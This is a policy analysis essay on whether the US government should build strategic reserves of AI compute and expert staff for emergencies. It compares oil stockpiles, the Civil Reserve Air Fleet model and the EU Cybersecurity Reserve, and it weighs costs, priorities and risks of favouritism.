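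The military's main constraint is that secret work can run only on certain machines. The Pentagon is also losing its older fallbacks. Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, and every US combatant command now uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). In Shelby's terms, this dependency may be changing from degradable to irreducible.

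### Three proposals from 2026

In a letter on 26 May 2026, OpenAI asked the leaders of both parties in Congress for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, power and technical staff with which the government could run the most advanced models. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, who wrote the letter, compares this supply with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of oil. Lehane cites Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as a success because researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model on it thanks to the machine already being in place.

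The example of Venado supports buying compute early, which is different from keeping some of it spare. Researchers used the machine for their ordinary work. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the government buying compute, since it sells models to the government and its newest ones need chips that the spy agencies lack.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, proposed a Strategic Compute Reserve for the Pentagon. In a video, SCSP (2026) argues that a war with China would take far more compute than the Pentagon plans to have. In peacetime, the Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres, then secure and certify them so they could switch to classified work in a war. SCSP's chair is Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google (AI Today, *From Cold War Strategies to AI Dominance*, 2025). Google could profit from such a reserve because it rents out compute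 and is one of eight companies that recently agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major on a fellowship at Georgetown University, made a bolder suggestion in a column, QOSHE's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI* (2026). Current rules allow classified work only in dedicated, government-controlled facilities. Carroll would let it run in ordinary commercial data centres under predefined emergency conditions, with software controlling who can see the data and removing it afterwards. She does not sell chips, though her own service would gain from the extra capacity.

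Carroll accepts that software controls are not foolproof and that foreign nationals may work in commercial data centres. She thinks the risk may be worth taking if the military can retrain a vital model in days instead of weeks. That depends on what leaks, because retraining a model quickly might do more harm than good if an enemy learned which targets the model was trained to detect.

Under both plans for commercial chips, the provider must also stop its customers' jobs and clear their data, and the military must bring in its own models and intelligence. Classified networks never connect to the public internet, so staff may have to carry the data in on disks. SCSP's version would be faster in an emergency because the sites would already be certified, but someone would have to pay for guards, locks and cleared staff in the years before. Carroll's version would cost less in peacetime but relies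 on security controls that the government has not yet approved for secret work.

### Buying for routine use or for emergencies

Several large purchases that look like reserves are mostly meant for everyday work. The White House has approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips for the spy agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congress must still approve the request, but the administration is moving $800 million from other programmes to buy capacity sooner. The agencies need the chips to test and use current models. If they fill the new machines with daily work that can't be interrupted, they will have no more spare capacity in an emergency than they have now.

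The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion in the 2027 budget for its AI Arsenal, a programme of government-owned data centres and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Stanley describes three sizes of site, from national centres of over 100 megawatts to portable units of up to one megawatt that can work without a connection. The portable units could serve as a standby for troops who lose their link to a larger centre. The larger sites would be a reserve only if the Pentagon kept some of their capacity free or used it for work that can be interrupted.

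Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports another line in the same budget, for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". This line may overlap with the $29.5 billion, so adding the two sums could count some of the money twice.

The armed forces are also leasing land to private data-centre companies. The Army expects access to computing power in exchange, according to Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*. The Air Force's sites will mainly serve commercial customers, not military missions, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. A data centre on a base is therefore a reserve only if the lease gives the military a right to use its chips in an emergency. Some leases may at least secure a power supply. In November 2026 the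 Pentagon offered land at nine more sites, on condition that the developers' power plants can run for 14 days without the grid, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД с боеприпасами* (2026).

National Compute, a new company, is building a network that pools chips from several cloud providers and rents them to researchers, firms and government agencies. Antena 3, summarising a Politico story, reports that the company has 750 megawatts allocated and wants two gigawatts by 2030. The 750 megawatts would power about 500,000 H100 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. The company also planned to give $100 million in computing credits to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) had already announced over $800 million in commitments from the programme's partners, including compute and credits.

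At $4.50 an hour, the $100 million would pay for about 2,500 H100s for a year. But credits pay for computing time without reserving any chips. Users of the network pay only for what they use, which keeps it cheap on normal days but gives nobody a reason to leave chips idle. Customers can book capacity for large projects, so a government could buy standby capacity there, as it could from any cloud company. The network would be more useful for moving work between suppliers when one fails, provided the others have spare capacity.

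### Why compute does not keep like oil

Oil and compute are both scarce and in few hands, and both matter in war. Aethir's blog post *Beyond the Chip* points out that the United States built its petroleum reserve after the 1973 Arab oil embargo and has used it in several crises since. The post recommends a similar reserve for compute. Aethir sells computing, so it would benefit from one.

Unlike oil, computing time can't be stored for later use. A government that wants 10,000 GPUs for a 30-day emergency needs 7.2 million GPU-hours. If hours could be saved, 822 GPUs could produce that many in a year. Because they can't, the government needs all 10,000 GPUs on the first day. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, holding them for ten years costs $3.9 billion. If one such emergency occurs in that time, each GPU-hour used costs about $550.

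Unlike oil, chips also become outdated in storage. The spy agencies already have chips, but can't run the newest versions of ChatGPT on them because those models need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. If the government had stockpiled the best chips of 2023, it would have the same problem today. Older chips can still be useful if a capable model runs on them. Anthropic's Mythos can run on the previous generation, and the White House let the National Security Agency keep using it partly for that reason, even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A reserve of older chips therefore needs a model that still runs on them and staff who keep testing the two together.

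Lehane concedes that oil and compute differ, and asks for compute that is "refreshable". Refreshing the reserve adds a large recurring cost. If chips stay useful for five years, the government has to replace a fifth of the reserve every year, competing for chips with companies that are already short of them. The reserve also needs people to run it and a working power connection, which for 10,000 H100s means 15 megawatts.

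The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute to both oil and steel production capacity. Steel capacity is the closer match because, like compute, it can't be saved for later if it goes unused. A country can, however, decide in advance which customers' orders its mills will postpone in a war. A few products of computing, such as the weights of a trained model, can be stored cheaply, so a government can concentrate on being able to run them.

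### The air-fleet model

The council, SCSP and Carroll all point to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines promise aircraft and crews to the military for emergencies but otherwise keep flying them for ordinary customers. In return, the airlines can compete for the military's peacetime transport contracts. The government pays for flights if it calls the aircraft up, but it pays no cash fee for keeping them on standby.

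A similar contract for compute would be much cheaper than a stockpile. If a cloud company accepted 50 cents an hour for the right to take over a GPU, 10,000 GPUs would cost $44 million a year. Using them for 30 days at $4.50 an hour would add $32 million. Over ten years with one such emergency, the total would be about $470 million, an eighth of the cost of holding the GPUs idle. The 50-cent fee is a guess, and the actual fee would depend on how much of the company's work can be interrupted.

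The fleet also shows how civilian capacity can help without taking on the most dangerous work. For the evacuation from Afghanistan in August 2021, the Pentagon called up 18 airliners to carry people onward from safer places, which left more military aircraft for the flights into Kabul. Commercial data centres could likewise take over unclassified work such as ordinary logistics.

This would help less with chips than it did with aircraft. A cargo plane freed from a safe route can fly a dangerous one, but a GPU in an unclassified data centre can't run classified work just because it is free. The need also grew more on the classified side during the Iran war, when classified use of Maven rose 89% and unclassified use 38%. A compute reserve modelled on the air fleet would therefore still need either sites certified in advance or a change in the rules.

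The same enemy could also attack a civilian fleet. In testimony, Stanley cited Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf as a sign that adversaries will attack the machines behind American AI. The government would therefore have to spread its rights across several locations and companies.

### Reserves of people

A government with spare chips still needs people who can investigate a compromised model. Most of these experts work outside government, and US federal hiring usually takes months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* therefore proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of outside experts who already have security clearances and whom the US government could call up in a crisis. It lists seven such crises that could happen within two to five years, including AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and unintended escalation caused by defence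 systems.

The institute also suggests "zero-hour" contracts, which both sides sign in advance and the government activates when needed. These are cheap, but they don't guarantee that experts will be available. If an attack affects several AI companies, they will want the same experts as the government. If only 40% of members could come, the corps would need 125 members to send 50. Conflicts of interest would leave even fewer available, since a developer's employee can hardly be impartial about a rival's model or their employer's own. Like backup overseers inside firms, members would also need practice on the systems they might have to take over.

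Europe already has a reserve of this kind for cyberattacks. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, in which private security companies agree in advance to help with serious incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs it with €36 million over three years. National cyber authorities, some associated countries outside the EU, and the team that protects the EU's institutions can ask for help with significant or large-scale incidents in critical sectors. Member states should get an answer within 48 hours.

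The budget of €12 million a year is small for 27 countries. At an assumed €1,500 a day, it would buy 8,000 days of expert work, or about 40 people working full time. One attack on several countries at once could occupy them all. The 48-hour limit for the answer is too long for a service with a four-hour impact tolerance, so the reserve can help with investigation and rebuilding but not with the first response.

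Under the Act, if the hours that the EU has paid for are not needed for an incident, the companies must convert them into preparation, such as testing an organisation's defences. The same rule would suit contracts for standby compute or AI experts. A government that had reserved 1,000 GPU-hours could use any left over for a failover test before the contract expired, and experts could use their spare hours to learn the systems they might have to oversee.

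### Who gets the reserve first

In a large emergency, requests will exceed the reserve. The EU's rules rank requests by factors such as the severity of the incident, the importance of the organisation affected and the risk of the damage spreading to other countries. The American blueprint leaves priorities to the programme office, which would judge proposals by their likely effect on the crisis. SCSP's and Carroll's plans serve only the military, so they don't need to rank military users against civilian ones.

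Ranking whole organisations rather than individual tasks wastes capacity. Suppose a reserve of 10,000 GPUs receives requests for 9,500 from the military, 1,000 from hospitals, 500 from power and water companies and 3,000 from researchers modelling an epidemic. If the military comes first, everyone else shares 500. But if 4,000 of the military's GPUs are for work that could wait a week, the reserve can postpone that work and meet all the urgent requests. Every user has a reason to call its work urgent, so the government could ask users to declare their minimum needs before an emergency and check the declarations during exercises.

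A government can also use the law to put its own orders first. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) notes that President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act in April 2026, covering the power grid and large energy projects. The grid determination uses a section of the Act that lets the government pay to expand supply. A separate part lets the government require companies to fill defence orders before those of other customers, and in principle these defence orders could include computing. Congress grants most of these powers for limited periods, so a plan that depends on them needs to allow for the possibility that they lapse.

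A government reserve can make other organizations' backups unavailable in the same emergency that disables their main systems. For example, a bank might pay for standby GPUs at a company that has also promised them to the military. In a war that included cyberattacks on banks, both would need the same chips, and the military would get them. Before signing, the bank should ask whether the provider may suspend its service to comply with a government order, and it should keep its most important fallback somewhere the order would not reach.

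### Cost, favouritism and state control

Carroll objects to stockpiles because they would sit idle between crises and compete with commercial buyers for scarce chips. A large government purchase could raise prices for the hospitals and utilities that a reserve might later need to help. Data centres also burden nearby communities. The one planned for an Army site in Texas could need more power than the city of El Paso, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026).

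The money may also go to well-connected companies. Stanley, who testified about the surge, supported xAI in a legal dispute over permits for its data centre. According to Mother Jones, he wrote that Grok's "continued operation and availability is a matter of paramount national security". If national security can excuse a company from permits, other companies will want their own data centres to count as part of a reserve. Congress has added few limits. Republicans rejected several data-centre amendments to a defence spending bill. The only data-centre rule added to the House committee's version of the defence authorisation bill would ban Chinese components in data centres on military bases.

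Open competition and published tests would reduce the risk of favouritism. A government could pay for a set number of GPUs that start within an agreed time, and withhold the fee from any supplier that fails an unannounced test. It would also need a reserve that runs models from more than one developer. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows how quickly a government can lose access to a model, although in that case the government caused the loss.

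That quarrel was about control, the hardest objection to answer. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models, but in a contract that was close to final in May 2026, the spy agencies accepted limits, including a ban on using the model on Americans' data. A company has much less power to insist on such limits once an emergency has begun and the government has a right to its machines. The reserve contract should therefore include them, set an end date for each activation, and allow a body outside the military to check how the government used the chips.
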